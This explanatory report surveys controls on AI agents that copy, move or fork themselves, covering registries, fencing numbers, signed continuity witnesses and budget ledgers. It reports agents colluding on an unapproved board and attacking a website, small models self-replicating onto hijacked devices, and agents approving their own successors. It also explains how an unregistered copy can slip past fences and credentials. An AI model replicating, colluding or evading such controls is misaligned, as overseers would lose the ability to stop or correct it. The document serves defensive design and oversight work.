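On 12 October, Anthropic reported self-replication experiments with smaller models on cheap and often poorly secured household devices, such as TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters completed parts of the process but struggled with the full sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*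 reports that, according to Anthropic, no fully autonomous replicator of this kind exists today. But Anthropic expected that small models could do this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), outside experts were divided over Anthropic's post. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth considering but warned against treating it as a prediction. Both views are compatible with the results, which concern simplified networks and an extrapolated trend.

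### Why separate instances aren't independent

Counting the instances of an agent doesn't establish how many independent parties there are. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents worked together despite being separate instances, although this was not self-replication.

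The same caution applies to any rule that counts agents. Suppose a supplier gives each new customer €500 of credit. If every copy of the purchasing agent counts as a customer, ten copies get €5,000. Credit limits and approval rules should therefore count principals instead of copies.

Courts may have to consider who is responsible for such a group. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over this and other alleged attacks. The state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The defendant is the company that ran the agents, regardless of how many there were.

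### Rules on who may copy

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement had no legal force and did not specify whose approval counts, so someone who had stolen the agent's files could satisfy the wording as well as the purchasing manager could.

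AI companies' rules mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which determine when the company must add safeguards or delay a release. They don't specify who may start a second purchasing agent for the furniture maker. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow models require stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red models require suspending development or deployment. Most of the models the lab tested were green for self-replication, some reasoning models were yellow, and none were red.

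Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication less weight in their rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated the ability to replicate as a reason to require stricter safeguards. In 2024 it reclassified replication as a "checkpoint" that didn't require them, and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Both companies relaxed these rules while test scores were rising, though they could argue that replication is dangerous mainly in combination with other abilities, such as hacking, which they can test separately.

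Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry would list every AI agent and the person or organisation legally responsible for it. An agent could copy itself only if the system registered each copy at that moment as a child of the original.

The owner would decide the conditions in advance, because agents can make copies faster than anyone could approve them. The conditions cover:

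- whether the agent may make copies, and for what purpose
- how many copies it may make, and how many generations deep
- which models, platforms and machines the copies may run on
- what each copy may do and spend, within the original's own limits
- how long each copy's credential lasts, and whether making the copy needs a further approval.

The furniture maker's rule for its trade-fair helpers already covers number, depth, lifetime and permitted outcomes. The limit on which machines can run copies is a useful addition because a copy on an unknown computer is harder to inspect and shut down than one on a server the company controls.

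AULA also deals with the approvals that copies request once they are running. If the main agent and three helpers each send the purchasing manager ten questions a day, she gets forty and will probably stop reading them carefully. AULA would set one limit for the whole group, and could suspend further copying until she catches up. An agent couldn't approve requests from a copy it had created.

Withdrawing an agent's permission would also cancel its copies' credentials, much as DelegateGuard revokes the grants that descend from a revoked one. The system would record how long each agent kept running after losing its legal authority. These features are sensible but untested. Blycha and colleagues plan to simulate different combinations of controls. Their design depends on registries, laws and cooperating businesses that mostly don't exist.

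### Three ways to treat a copy

A registry entry establishes that a copy exists, but someone must still decide what the copy owns and owes. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) describes three possible answers.

| | New participant | Temporary executor | Successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original's owner, who licenses it | The copy |
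| Who has to do a job | The copy that accepted it | The executor assigned to that job | The whole family of copies, until one has done it |
| Who gets paid | The copy | The owner of the skill | The copy that did the job |
| What happens to the original's commitments | They stay with the original | They stay with the original | The copy shares its standing commitment, but not its bank balance |

In a small simulation, 16 planning agents and their 16 copies did 64 jobs for eight customers. The technical work was identical under all three arrangements, including the routes chosen and the completion times. But the first and third arrangements ended with 40 economic participants, and the second with 24, because its 64 temporary executors never had accounts.

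A copy's status affects who is responsible for the original's unfinished commitments. Suppose the purchasing agent promises on Monday to confirm a veneer delivery by Friday. The company copies the agent on Tuesday and retires the original on Wednesday. If the copy is a new participant, it has no duty to confirm the delivery. If it was a temporary executor for a single price comparison, the promise stayed with the original, and someone has to reassign it. If it is a successor, it shares the promise and should confirm the delivery.

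If the company keeps both the original agent and its successor, each might leave the confirmation to the other, or they might confirm different dates. They need a shared record of what each has already done. If they also share a budget, the system has to divide it in the same step that creates the copy. Gurney and Morstatter's simulation didn't examine these failures. Every job in it succeeded and every original agent started with an empty account, so it shows that the three arrangements can run but not which works best.

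These arrangements determine how accounts and contracts treat a copy, but none of them makes it a legal person. Blycha and colleagues point out that an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense either. Under AULA, all the copies act on behalf of one responsible person, however many registry entries they have. Gurney and Morstatter mention legal proposals that go further by putting all the copies inside one stable legal container.

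The temporary executor seems the best fit for the trade-fair helpers because it adds no accounts that someone has to close later. An agent that takes over from a retired one should usually count as a successor, since suppliers will expect it to keep the old agent's promises. The company could treat a copy for the second workshop as a new participant if that workshop has its own budget and manager, but it should not do so just to collect another €500 of credit.

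### What outsiders can refuse

A criminal won't register copies, and neither will an agent that has escaped its owner's control. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA can't stop someone from copying a model with public weights onto hardware outside the system, but they argue that it would still reduce what an unregistered copy could get from banks, airlines and other businesses. The strength of that argument depends on how much the copy needs from others.

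Cloud providers can refuse to rent a machine to a copy. In the Fudan study, a refusal by the login server would have ended each trial at the first step. A real provider could verify customers and require separate permission for each new machine. These checks are easier than judging what a customer's programs are doing, but they don't help if the copy runs on a machine the customer already rents or on one it has broken into.

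A provider of hosted models has more power over copies that depend on its servers, because it can stop them by cancelling their credential, wherever their files are. If the original uses the same credential, it stops too. Giving each instance its own credential would let the provider stop only the unauthorised one. A thief could still connect stolen files to a different provider. Sites that distribute model weights can refuse new downloads but can't take back files people already have.

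Credential issuers can refuse a new credential to any copy without a registry entry, much as Carleton's proposed platform retires agents. An unregistered copy of the purchasing agent could still compare prices, but it couldn't place orders after its last token expired. This control works only if the services the copy deals with check credentials properly. The copy could also use a stolen bearer token until someone revokes the token.

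A model with public weights running on a hijacked TV box avoids most of these refusals, because it doesn't rent a computer or use a hosted model and may not need to log in anywhere as a legitimate customer. The main defence in that case is to secure the devices, as Anthropic urges. Some hosts might also choose not to cooperate. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses Moltbunker, a project that would supposedly let agents run on machines outside any person's direct control. The essay calls it a likely crypto scam, but says a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

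*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly concludes that controls depend increasingly on shared infrastructure and collective action when agents operate on the open internet, where no single organisation governs all of them. A supplier that refuses unregistered agents may lose orders to a competitor that accepts them, so a few large payment companies or a law would probably have to set the requirement for everyone.

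Registration would work better for copies that nobody is trying to hide. If everyone at the company forgets about one of the trade-fair helpers and it is still running a week later, its registration will have expired and the procurement system can refuse its orders.

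## Enoch: moving one agent between models and machines without leaving two in charge

A registry lists deliberate copies of an agent, but moving an agent also leaves an unwanted copy on the old machine. Suppose the purchasing agent at the furniture maker's second workshop moves from the manager's laptop to a server. If the copy on the laptop keeps ordering after the move, the workshop may get its plywood twice. If that copy stops and the one on the server never starts, the workshop gets none.

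Enoch, the open-source system that Zhao and Zhao built for persistent agents, has a procedure for such moves.

### What belongs to the agent

Zhao and Zhao define an agent as its identity, its memory and its "body". The identity is a record of its name, relationships and values, the memory includes unfinished tasks, and the body is the code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the program that runs it (the harness), the machine and the chat accounts are replaceable. An agent that loses its last chat account still exists, although nobody can reach it by chat.

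Enoch keeps an agent's body in a public code repository and its identity and memories in private files, so downloading the code doesn't copy anyone's agent. A server can get the code from the repository, the memories from an encrypted backup, and the passwords from its own credential store. A manifest lists the version and fingerprint of each part, so the server can check that they belong together.

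After a move, the new model starts an empty conversation and reads the identity, memories and open tasks from the files. If the manager mentioned in chat that a supplier is closing for August and the agent never saved it, the new model won't have that information. A move doesn't transfer live connections either. In *Wactorz* (2026), another system that moves agents, an open camera or network connection blocks a move unless the operator forces it. If the operator does, the system lists what it left behind.

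Leaving the model out of the definition makes sense for record-keeping but complicates trust. The manager lets the agent place orders under €2,000 without asking her because she has watched one model do it for months. Enoch still treats the agent as the same one after the model changes, though she has never seen the new model buy anything. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that a rightful successor may behave differently, and say that a move should either preserve permissions or deliberately revise them. Revising them seems wiser when the model changes, at least until the new one has placed a few orders under supervision.

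### Six steps from the laptop to the server

Enoch tracks who is in charge with an *authority epoch*, a number that increases whenever control passes on. Kleppmann (2016) explains the principle with two programs that take turns writing to a shared file. The first program gets number 33, freezes, and loses its turn. The second gets 34 and writes. When the first resumes and tries to write with 33, the storage service refuses because it has already accepted a write with 34. The first program can't reliably do this check itself, because it might freeze again between checking and writing.

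Suppose the laptop is working under number 7. The move then goes as follows:

1. *Fence.* The laptop stops taking new work, finishes or cancels the order in progress, and raises the number to 8. Enoch now refuses any process on the laptop that still uses 7.
2. *Checkpoint.* Enoch saves the identity, the memories, the open tasks, the version of the code and the agent's place in each chat.
3. *Validate.* The server checks the fingerprints and file formats. It also checks that it can do what the open tasks require, before it changes any of its own files.
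4. *Bind.* The server connects to its model and chat accounts, using its own credentials.
5. *Restore.* The server installs the memories and tasks but doesn't accept any work yet.
6. *Verify and resume.* The server runs its health checks and takes number 9. It then finds out what happened to any order whose outcome is uncertain, and continues the same tasks.

The server's number must be higher than both the number in the manifest and any number the server has used before. The same rule applies if the agent later returns to the laptop, so the laptop can't resume under its old number, 8.

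What a crash does depends on when it happens:

| When the move breaks off | Who may act | What the manager can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the laptop raises its number | The laptop | Restart the agent there |
| After that, but before the server takes 9 | Nobody | Try again, or cancel the move |
| After the server takes 9 | The server | Restart the agent there, and leave the laptop fenced |
| The server has taken 9, but the manager doesn't know and cancels the move | Both | Stop one of them and look for duplicate orders |

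The situation in the second row can last a while. If the server loses power while copying files, Enoch won't activate the incomplete copy through its normal interface. But Zhao and Zhao have not demonstrated automatic recovery from every such crash, so someone may have to clean up by hand.

The last row is the dangerous one. Suppose the manager's internet connection fails at 14:04 and the server takes number 9 at 14:05. She sees no confirmation, concludes that the move failed, and cancels it. Enoch doesn't contact the server to check that it is inactive, but relies on her to establish this. The numbers don't help because each machine keeps its own count, so the laptop continues from 8 and could well take 9 too. Without a confirmation, she should treat the outcome as unknown and shut the server down through the cloud provider before she restarts the laptop.

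Restoring a laptop from a backup made before the move could have the same effect, because the restored laptop would have no fence. Restored checkpoints raise this problem too.

### A shared record of who is in charge

A shared directory would remove this guesswork. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a single directory that records which machine may change the agent's official state. Fencing deletes the laptop's entry, and a later step enters the server. The steps are separate so that a crash between them leaves no machine in charge instead of two. If the server turns out to have failed, the operator can name a different one. This raises the number again, so the first server can't take over if it recovers.

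Zhao and Zhao mention this design as one way to meet Enoch's requirement for a single authority, but they haven't combined the two. He and Yu tested the logic on a small model of the protocol. A program tried every possible sequence of up to seven steps and reached 2,808,230 different states, none of which broke the rules. This is good evidence for the logic within the model's limits, but the test didn't cover a real database losing power or a network splitting in two.

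There also has to be only one directory. As *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out, if two authorities can each declare themselves current, exclusive ownership has already failed. But the directory is one more thing that can break down, and if neither machine can reach it, neither can safely take over. For the workshop, a late order is probably less harmful than a duplicate one, so this risk seems acceptable.

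### The moves that Zhao and Zhao tried

Zhao and Zhao first followed one agent that was already in use and had real memories as it moved from a laptop to a desktop and back. On the laptop, they then switched its harness from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code and its model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5. Finally, they switched its chat account from Slack to Telegram. The identity record, memories, code version and 22 old task numbers all survived.

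The agent had no unfinished work during these moves. The researchers saw it connect to Telegram and send its startup message, but they didn't test whether it would answer a user there.

A separate test did move an unfinished task. On a laptop, the model tidied four records, then the system saved the result and paused. A desktop imported the task, checked the saved file against its fingerprint, and had the model calculate the totals, which were 28 in each of two categories. Afterwards, the laptop refused to restart the agent.

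The repeated test moved agents from Codex to Muse, an assistant whose underlying model the researchers couldn't identify, and back. Codex added three numbers, Muse multiplied the result, and Codex then had to recall the answer and the marker each side had left in the agent's memory. One qualification run passed, and then all five round trips succeeded on the first attempt. Five controls, which did the same arithmetic on one machine without moving the agent, also succeeded on the first attempt. Because neither group had any failures, the controls mainly show that the task was easy.

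In another case, the researchers killed the process that was waiting for Muse's answer. The saved subtotal survived, a new process sent a new request, and the task finished once. When the researchers submitted a reply to the old request, Enoch rejected it. They did not test a crash halfway through a payment, which is how Bob got his second $500.

Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%. The test also relied heavily on a human operator, who passed the requests to Muse through its chat window. All the Muse cases shared one conversation, so Muse's answers about the agent's identity are weak evidence that a fresh session would recall it. The researchers disclosed an earlier pilot that had needed repairs by the operator, but left it out of the count.

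The most relevant result for security is that all 14 old installations refused to run the agent after handing it on. This covers all seven round trips (the qualification run, the five ordinary ones and the interrupted one).

Zhao and Zhao set six conditions, which they call invariants, for a valid move. None of them has complete evidence.

| Invariant | What a move must ensure | Evidence | What nobody has tested |
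| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and lineage | The identity record stays the same unless someone with authority changes it | Exact match in the round trips | An authorised change of identity in a live agent |
| Memory | Memories and tasks carry on and don't silently reset | Preserved memories and task numbers | A sudden crash while Enoch converts files |
| Body | The code stays the same unless someone separately approves a new version | Enoch rejected a mismatched import | A move combined with a code change |
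| Authority | At most one cooperating instance is in charge | 14 refusals by old installations | A detached copy, or a crash during an outside action |
| Capability | Enoch reports anything the new machine can't do | A scripted task stopped when a required feature was missing | The loss of a capability during a live move |
| Self-description | The name of the model, machine or chat account doesn't replace the agent's own | The agent gave its installed name | A deliberate attempt to confuse it |

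The last condition matters because a new model may well answer "Claude" or "Codex" when asked its name. An agent that introduces itself to suppliers under its model's name will confuse their records.

### Copies that ignore the number

The 14 old installations didn't run because their own software checked the fence. Someone who has the files can delete that check, or bypass Enoch and send the agent's Slack token straight to Slack, which doesn't check Enoch's numbers. Enoch's guarantee doesn't cover a copy run this way. This limitation is decisive because whoever took the OpenClaw files in February had no reason to check whether another instance was in charge.

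Outside services can close the gap by checking the number themselves. The workshop's procurement system is a good candidate because the company controls it. In Kleppmann's example, the storage service rejects 33 only after it has received 34. A procurement system that worked this way would keep accepting the laptop's orders until the server placed its first one, so someone should enter the new number in it as part of the move. Whoever is in charge of the handover also has to sign the number. Otherwise a thief could send an order under number 50, and the system would then reject the rightful agent's orders, which carry the number 9.

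The budget-conservation paper adds that the check belongs at the last trusted point before the action takes effect. The system may still report the outcome of an earlier order to the old instance that placed it, as long as it accepts no new orders from that instance. This helps when nobody is sure after a move whether Monday's plywood order went through.

The company can't add such a check to somebody else's service. According to the documentation of Postiz, a tool for scheduling social-media posts, Telegram allows only one connected process per bot token, and two installations with the same token keep disconnecting each other. The manager would at least see errors in the log, but Telegram can't determine which installation is the successor.

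The system in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) is stricter. It refuses a second connection under the same name while the first is alive, and never readmits a connection it has replaced. This prevents two connections from repeatedly replacing each other, but on its own it favours whoever connects first. A thief with the right credentials could connect during the pause in a move, when neither the laptop nor the server is running.

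Cancelling credentials is the more general remedy. Enoch's fourth step already lets the server use its own credentials, so the company could cancel the laptop's at the same time. A forgotten laptop and a thief's copy of its files would then both lose access, except through any tokens that services accept until they expire. Doing this at every move would be sensible, even when nobody suspects a theft.

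This is a point in favour of treating agents as ordinary workloads, since an outside service that issues short-lived credentials to one machine at a time would largely prevent two copies of an agent from being in charge at once. The service still needs a reliable record of the handover to determine which machine now runs the agent.

### Who authorised the change, and on what evidence

Such a record has to show more than a resemblance between the new files and the old ones. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to check it, using the agent's old state, its new state and a "witness", which is a signed record of the change between them. The witness states who authorised the change, exactly what changed and what evidence supports it. It also includes a receipt proving that a trusted service stored the proposed new state, but not that anyone approved it.

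Suppose somebody proposes to correct the agent's note that the veneer supplier delivers nine days late. The new figure is three days, and the evidence is a set of delivery records. The test can return three verdicts:

- VALID, if the person who signed may make this change and the delivery records support three days.
- INVALID, if the records show eight days, or the company's rules don't let this person change the agent's notes.
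- INDETERMINATE, if the records are unavailable and nothing else is wrong.

A known violation takes precedence over missing evidence, so if the signer has no authority and the delivery records are also unavailable, the verdict is INVALID. The third verdict lets the company wait for the records and try again. With only a yes or no, the company would either let an unsupported change through or reject a good one because a file was missing.

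Eight groups of checks cover the agent's ancestry, the signer's authority, sources, past events, dates, beliefs, relationships with other parties, and protected rules. The verifier also applies the declared change to the old state and compares the result with the new state, which exposes any edit missing from the witness. Authority to propose a kind of change isn't enough. If the company's policy forbids deleting the agent's spending rule, a deletion is INVALID even if correctly signed by someone who may amend other rules.

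### Why comparing states can't identify the successor

He and Yu give a short proof that comparing files can't, in general, show that the server's copy is the same agent as the laptop's, even if both have the same memories.

Suppose the manager and a warehouse worker each submit a request for a successor to the purchasing agent. They attach byte-identical files, and each signs with their own genuine key. The company's rules allow the manager to appoint a successor but forbid the warehouse worker to do so, so only the manager's request is authorised.

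A judge who sees only the files sees the same thing in both cases, so the chance of each verdict is the same. This holds whether the judge is a program that compares the files word by word, a language model, or a person flipping a coin. A judge who accepts the manager's request 90% of the time will also accept the warehouse worker's 90% of the time, and a judge who never accepts the worker's request can't accept the manager's. Answering "can't tell" both times avoids accepting the worker's request, but it doesn't identify the successor.

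Questioning the two agents doesn't help tell them apart. If they have the same files and respond in the same way, they will do equally well on any test that doesn't check who signed the request.

The theorem is roughly that you can't tell from an agent's files who authorised them if the files don't record it. This may seem obvious, but it is worth stating because an agent that remembers last year's prices and answers to the right name is very convincing. The proof doesn't show that He and Yu's particular format is necessary. The judge needs some information that differs between the two requests, and an entry in a trusted registry would work as well as a signed witness.

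As He and Yu acknowledge, the witness has a similar weakness. If a thief copies the authorised agent's files and the manager's complete signed record, the verifier receives the same documents from both places and gives the same verdict. To tell which running machine is the rightful one, a service needs something the thief couldn't copy, such as a signature from a key in the server's security chip.

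### The results on 576 synthetic cases

He and Yu wrote a program that generates changes of 24 types. Ten are legitimate, such as learning a fact or correcting an error. Ten are invalid, such as inventing a past event or claiming succession without authority. In the remaining four, some evidence is missing or in conflict. The main test set had 24 cases of each type, or 576 in all, and the verifier gave the expected verdict on every one. He and Yu also ran three simpler methods on the same cases:

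| Method | Legitimate changes accepted | Invalid changes accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar wording in the old and new states | 78.8% | 60.0% |
| Overlap between old and new memories | 100% | 100% |
| Ancestry checks only | 100% | 80.0% |
| Cognitive Continuity Test | 100% | 0% |

The wording method does badly on both valid and invalid cases, because learning something new can alter the files more than a small forgery does. The 80.0% for ancestry checks follows from how He and Yu built the test set. Only two of the ten invalid types involve a fault in the ancestry, so a method that checks only ancestry misses the other eight. A real attacker might use those two types far more often, or not at all.

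The perfect score needs similar caution because the expected verdicts come from the same rules that the verifier applies. Matching all 576 shows that the program follows its specification, but not that the rules are right. He and Yu say that a fair comparison would be with an ordinary signed log that has the same evidence and equally detailed checks, but they haven't made that comparison.

No agent ran in any of these cases. The "change of model" replaced one model name with another in a file, and the "crash recovery" began from a state that somebody had already recovered. The evidence came in structured fields, labelled with the exact claim it supported, whereas the purchasing agent would have to extract it from a supplier's unstructured email. Evidence can also be false even when it is genuine, as with signed memories.

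Verification speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A simple change took about 6 milliseconds to verify, and the largest combined change, with 256 edits, 256 pieces of evidence and 32 outside assessments, took about 173 milliseconds. Those times exclude fetching the evidence and producing the assessments, which would probably take longer.

The test also evaluates a past change, and its result doesn't expire. The laptop's last update before the move remains VALID after the server takes over, so the procurement system still has to check which machine is in charge now before it accepts an order.

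## A ledger that divides authority when agents are replaced, forked or rolled back

Enoch is meant to leave exactly one instance in charge after a move, but sometimes a company wants two. The furniture maker might split its purchasing agent into a plywood buyer and a veneer buyer, each with its own scripts. The company then has to decide how much of the old agent's allowance each buyer gets, and keep that division when it later replaces one of them.

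*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang of the company Accentrust, proposes an external ledger to divide authority when agents are replaced, forked or rolled back. Zhu and Wang call the controlled transfer of permissions from one version of an agent to the next *authorisation succession*.

### Two successors with 100 units each

Zhu and Wang start with a counterexample. An agent is allowed to make certain payments, spend up to 100 units and occupy one slot for running programs. It produces two new versions of itself, and a reviewer checks each one separately, finds the changes harmless, and lets it keep the old agent's permissions. Together, the two versions can spend 200 units and occupy two slots.

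Checking versions one at a time is sensible as long as an agent has only one successor. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a rule for that case. The user's grant lists the kinds of change the agent may go through and sets a limit on its actions that the agent cannot raise. If the agent changes in an unlisted way, a monitor suspends the grant, even if the next action would be harmless. According to Zhu and Wang, this rule doesn't settle how several live successors should share one grant.

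Duplicated budgets also occur in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agent software overrunning its budget, all from public problem reports. Eleven entries in the catalogue involve sub-agents racing each other for the same budget. When Khan reproduced this pattern, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions written more carefully, including one that used an ordinary counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 runs each. The problem recurs in independent projects, but the catalogue can't show how common it is because Khan went looking for overruns.

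A locked counter that holds a shared running total in the procurement system would already keep the two buyers within 100 units, which is a fair objection to building anything more elaborate. But the plywood buyer could use up the whole allowance before the veneer buyer places an order. The counter also doesn't help the company find and stop every agent that descends from a bad one.

### The body, the generation and the allocation

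When people call something "the same agent", they may mean any of three things that Zhu and Wang record separately.

The *body* is the agent's code and configuration. The prototype identifies it by a hash of eight fields, including the code, model choice, skills and memory policy. The hash does not cover the memories themselves, so a poisoned note in memory would not change it.

A *generation* is one authorised lifetime of a body. If the company installs the same files twice, it has two generations of one body. The ledger gives each generation a serial number and never reuses it. The generation's identifier is a hash of that number, the body's fingerprint, the generation's single parent, all earlier ancestors and the original grant.

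A generation's *allocation* consists of its permitted actions, its budget and, in the general model, the number of agents that may hold a permission at once.

Suppose the purchasing agent runs version A in March and version B in April, and the company returns to version A in May. The fingerprints for March and May match, so the company can reuse what it learned about the code. But the May agent is a new generation and the March approval is for the March generation, so the company needs to issue a new one. Suppliers needn't notice, because the agent can keep its public name when its ledger identifier changes.

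### How a replacement works

Five components outside the agent share the work:

- The *registry* records every generation, with its body and its parent.
- The *ledger* keeps the allocations, the spending and the revocations, and handles changes one at a time.
- *Independent evidence* comes from a reviewer whom the proposer of the new version doesn't control.
- The *coordinator* proposes changes but can't override the ledger.
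- The *effect broker* checks each protected action against the ledger before it takes effect.

A replacement goes through four steps:

1. The new version runs in quarantine, and the registry lists it as a proposal. It has no permissions yet.
2. The reviewer approves this exact version.
3. The coordinator asks the ledger to reserve the old agent's remaining allowance for the new one. The old agent can't start any new spending while the reservation lasts.
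4. The ledger checks the conditions again. In one indivisible operation, it then fences the old agent and activates the new one.

When an agent forks, the ledger checks all the children together and activates them in the same operation that fences the parent. New orders therefore come only from the parent before this operation and only from the children after it.

A fork always retires the parent, which doesn't quite suit the trade fair, where the main agent should keep working while three helpers collect quotes. The company could instead fork the main agent into four, with one continuing its work. But the helpers couldn't return their unspent money to the main agent, because the protocol has no way to merge two lines. A companion paper by Zhu and Wang, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, allows merging as long as no unit of budget is counted twice.

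### Dividing 100 units

Suppose the furniture maker counts its purchasing agent's €10,000 allowance as 100 units of €100. This invented example follows the protocol's rules.

| Event | Spent so far | Left for active agents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent starts | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| It spends 30 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| It forks into a plywood buyer and a veneer buyer | 30 | 40 + 30 | 100 |
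| The plywood buyer spends 15 | 45 | 25 + 30 | 100 |
| The company rolls the plywood buyer back | 45 | 25 + 30 | 100 |
| The company revokes the original agent | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The agent has 70 units to pass on when it forks. The company could give the successors fewer, but nobody could then use the rest, because the parent has retired and the ledger doesn't allow leftover units to be assigned later.

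The plywood buyer's script then turns out to be faulty, so the company restores the earlier code. If it restores a full checkpoint, the agent's notes may still list 40 units. The replacement gets at most 25, because its limit comes from the ledger, which counts the 15 units' worth of plywood already on its way. The replacement also needs a fresh approval, even though its code has been approved before.

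Whatever code the replacement runs, the ledger records it as a descendant of the faulty buyer. If the operator later revokes the faulty buyer as a precaution, the repaired one stops too. The precaution is unnecessary because the rollback has already fenced the faulty buyer.

Suppose the company discovers that somebody tampered with the original agent before the fork. Revoking that agent still has an effect after it has retired, because each generation's record contains a mark for itself and one for every ancestor. Revocation puts the original agent's mark on a permanent list, and the broker refuses any new request from a generation whose record contains a listed mark. Both buyers have the original agent's mark, so the broker refuses new requests from them and their descendants. The company doesn't need to find every copy first. If a descendant is on a laptop that has been off for a week,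 the broker refuses the next order it tries to place.

Revocation doesn't undo orders that the broker accepted a minute earlier. It can also be hard to confirm that no work is still in progress. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes cases in which cancelling tokens or ending processes is not enough. A service can't confirm that work under an old permission has ended if it offers no reliable way to query or block a request, no expiry and no final receipt.

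To put either buyer back to work, the company has to authorise it again from outside the old line. Zhu and Wang call this an independent re-root. Someone the agent's proposer doesn't control issues a new grant, an independent reviewer approves the agent, and the ledger creates one new generation without a parent. The new grant can't be the old permissions under a new name.

The protocol allows a re-root only when no agent in the population is active. The company meets that condition by revoking the original agent. But if it had revoked only the plywood line, it would have to stop the veneer buyer, which was not at fault, before re-rooting the plywood buyer. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking permissions in workflows that cross company boundaries, is less disruptive. It lets an agent hold authority from several sources and keeps the agent active while at least one of them remains valid.

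A new grant also starts with nothing spent. The ledger permanently caps what the active agents may have left to spend at any moment, so the new grant can't exceed 100 units. But the 45 units already spent don't count toward that cap, so total spending could reach 145. If the finance department meant 100 units for the whole month, whoever issues the new grant has to set it at 55. The protocol has no operation for topping up a grant, so even an ordinary monthly allowance would apparently require a re-root every month, with a moment when no agent is active.

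### Six failures, and two that are harder than they look

Zhu and Wang list six failures that can occur even though each step looks acceptable by itself. The examples here come from the purchasing department.

| Failure | Example | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied budget | Each buyer gets the full 100 units | The ledger divides what the parent has left |
| Combined permissions | One agent may read the company's highest acceptable price, another may email suppliers, and together they email the price | The broker judges the complete action |
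| Surviving descendant | A helper comes back online with a permission from an agent that the company has revoked | The broker checks all the helper's ancestors |
| Two agents in charge | The system crashes after starting the new agent and before stopping the old one | One operation does both |
| Replayed rollback | A restored agent presents its old approval and old budget | It needs a new approval and gets only what is left |
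| Self-approval | The agent starts a reviewer that approves the agent's next version | The reviewer and the proposer must have different controllers |

Combined permissions are probably the hardest to control. Zhu and Wang describe an action by all its relevant properties together, such as its operation, data, destination and purpose. Permission to read the price and permission to email suppliers therefore don't add up to permission to email them the price. But the broker still has to recognise the price in the email. If the first agent tells the second that "52 would be fine", the email may look harmless unless something has tracked where the number came from.

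The prototype doesn't attempt this. It treats each permission as a label with no further meaning and lets only one active agent hold a given label. It would reject a fork in which both buyers had the label "place orders", so one would need "order plywood" and the other "order veneer". The three trade-fair helpers couldn't share the label "read supplier notes" either, which seems needlessly strict, since reading the notes doesn't use them up.

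The rule against self-approval is based on who controls the reviewer, so approvals from reviewers that the purchasing agent started don't count. The prototype would still accept an independent reviewer who approves everything unread, because it records only a fingerprint of the reviewer's evidence and the word "APPROVE". It also relies on a fixed list of who controls whom, and wouldn't detect a reviewer who secretly works for the proposer.

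A good track record does not replace independent approval. Zhang and Zhang point out that test results and task histories often come from the same session that would gain authority from them. They accept such evidence to decide how much of an existing limit an agent may use, but not to raise the limit. After fifty good orders, the plywood buyer might be allowed to use its full limit of 40 units at once instead of 10 at a time. Raising the limit to 60 would require a new decision by the user.

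### Why the total can't grow

For budgets, the conservation condition is:

C + Σ b(g) ≤ B

Here B is the original grant, C is everything agents have spent under it, and b(g) is what active agent g has left. The sum covers all active agents under the grant. After the rollback in the example, spending plus remaining budgets comes to 45 + (25 + 30) = 100. A second condition, Σ b(g) ≤ P, keeps the active agents' combined remaining budgets at or below the permanent ceiling P, even after a re-root.

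The proof is by induction. It shows that the first condition holds at the start and that no permitted operation can break it:

- At the start C is 0, and the only agent has at most B.
- An order for d units raises C by d and lowers the buyer's b(g) by d, so the total stays the same.
- A replacement, fork or rollback removes the old agent's remaining budget from the sum and adds the successors' budgets, which together can't be larger.
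- A revocation removes agents from the sum and leaves C unchanged.
- If an agent sends the same request again under the same number, the ledger returns the first receipt and deducts nothing.
- A re-root leaves the old total alone and starts a new one under its own grant.

An agent with 70 units could therefore have a thousand descendants, and together they would still have no more than 70 units. This limit depends on the ledger fencing the parent and activating its descendants in one indivisible operation. If the ledger activated the two buyers before it fenced their parent, the total would briefly be 30 + 70 + 70 = 170, and a crash at that moment could make the error last.

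Conservation alone is not new. Telescript deducted a child's allowance from its parent's in 1995, and *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) has a similar proof for agents that delegate tasks. Zhu and Wang acknowledge the 2026 paper. They contribute a single set of rules for budgets, replacement, revocation and rollback, so that an agent can't use one operation to get around the limits on another.

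### 32 cases with known answers

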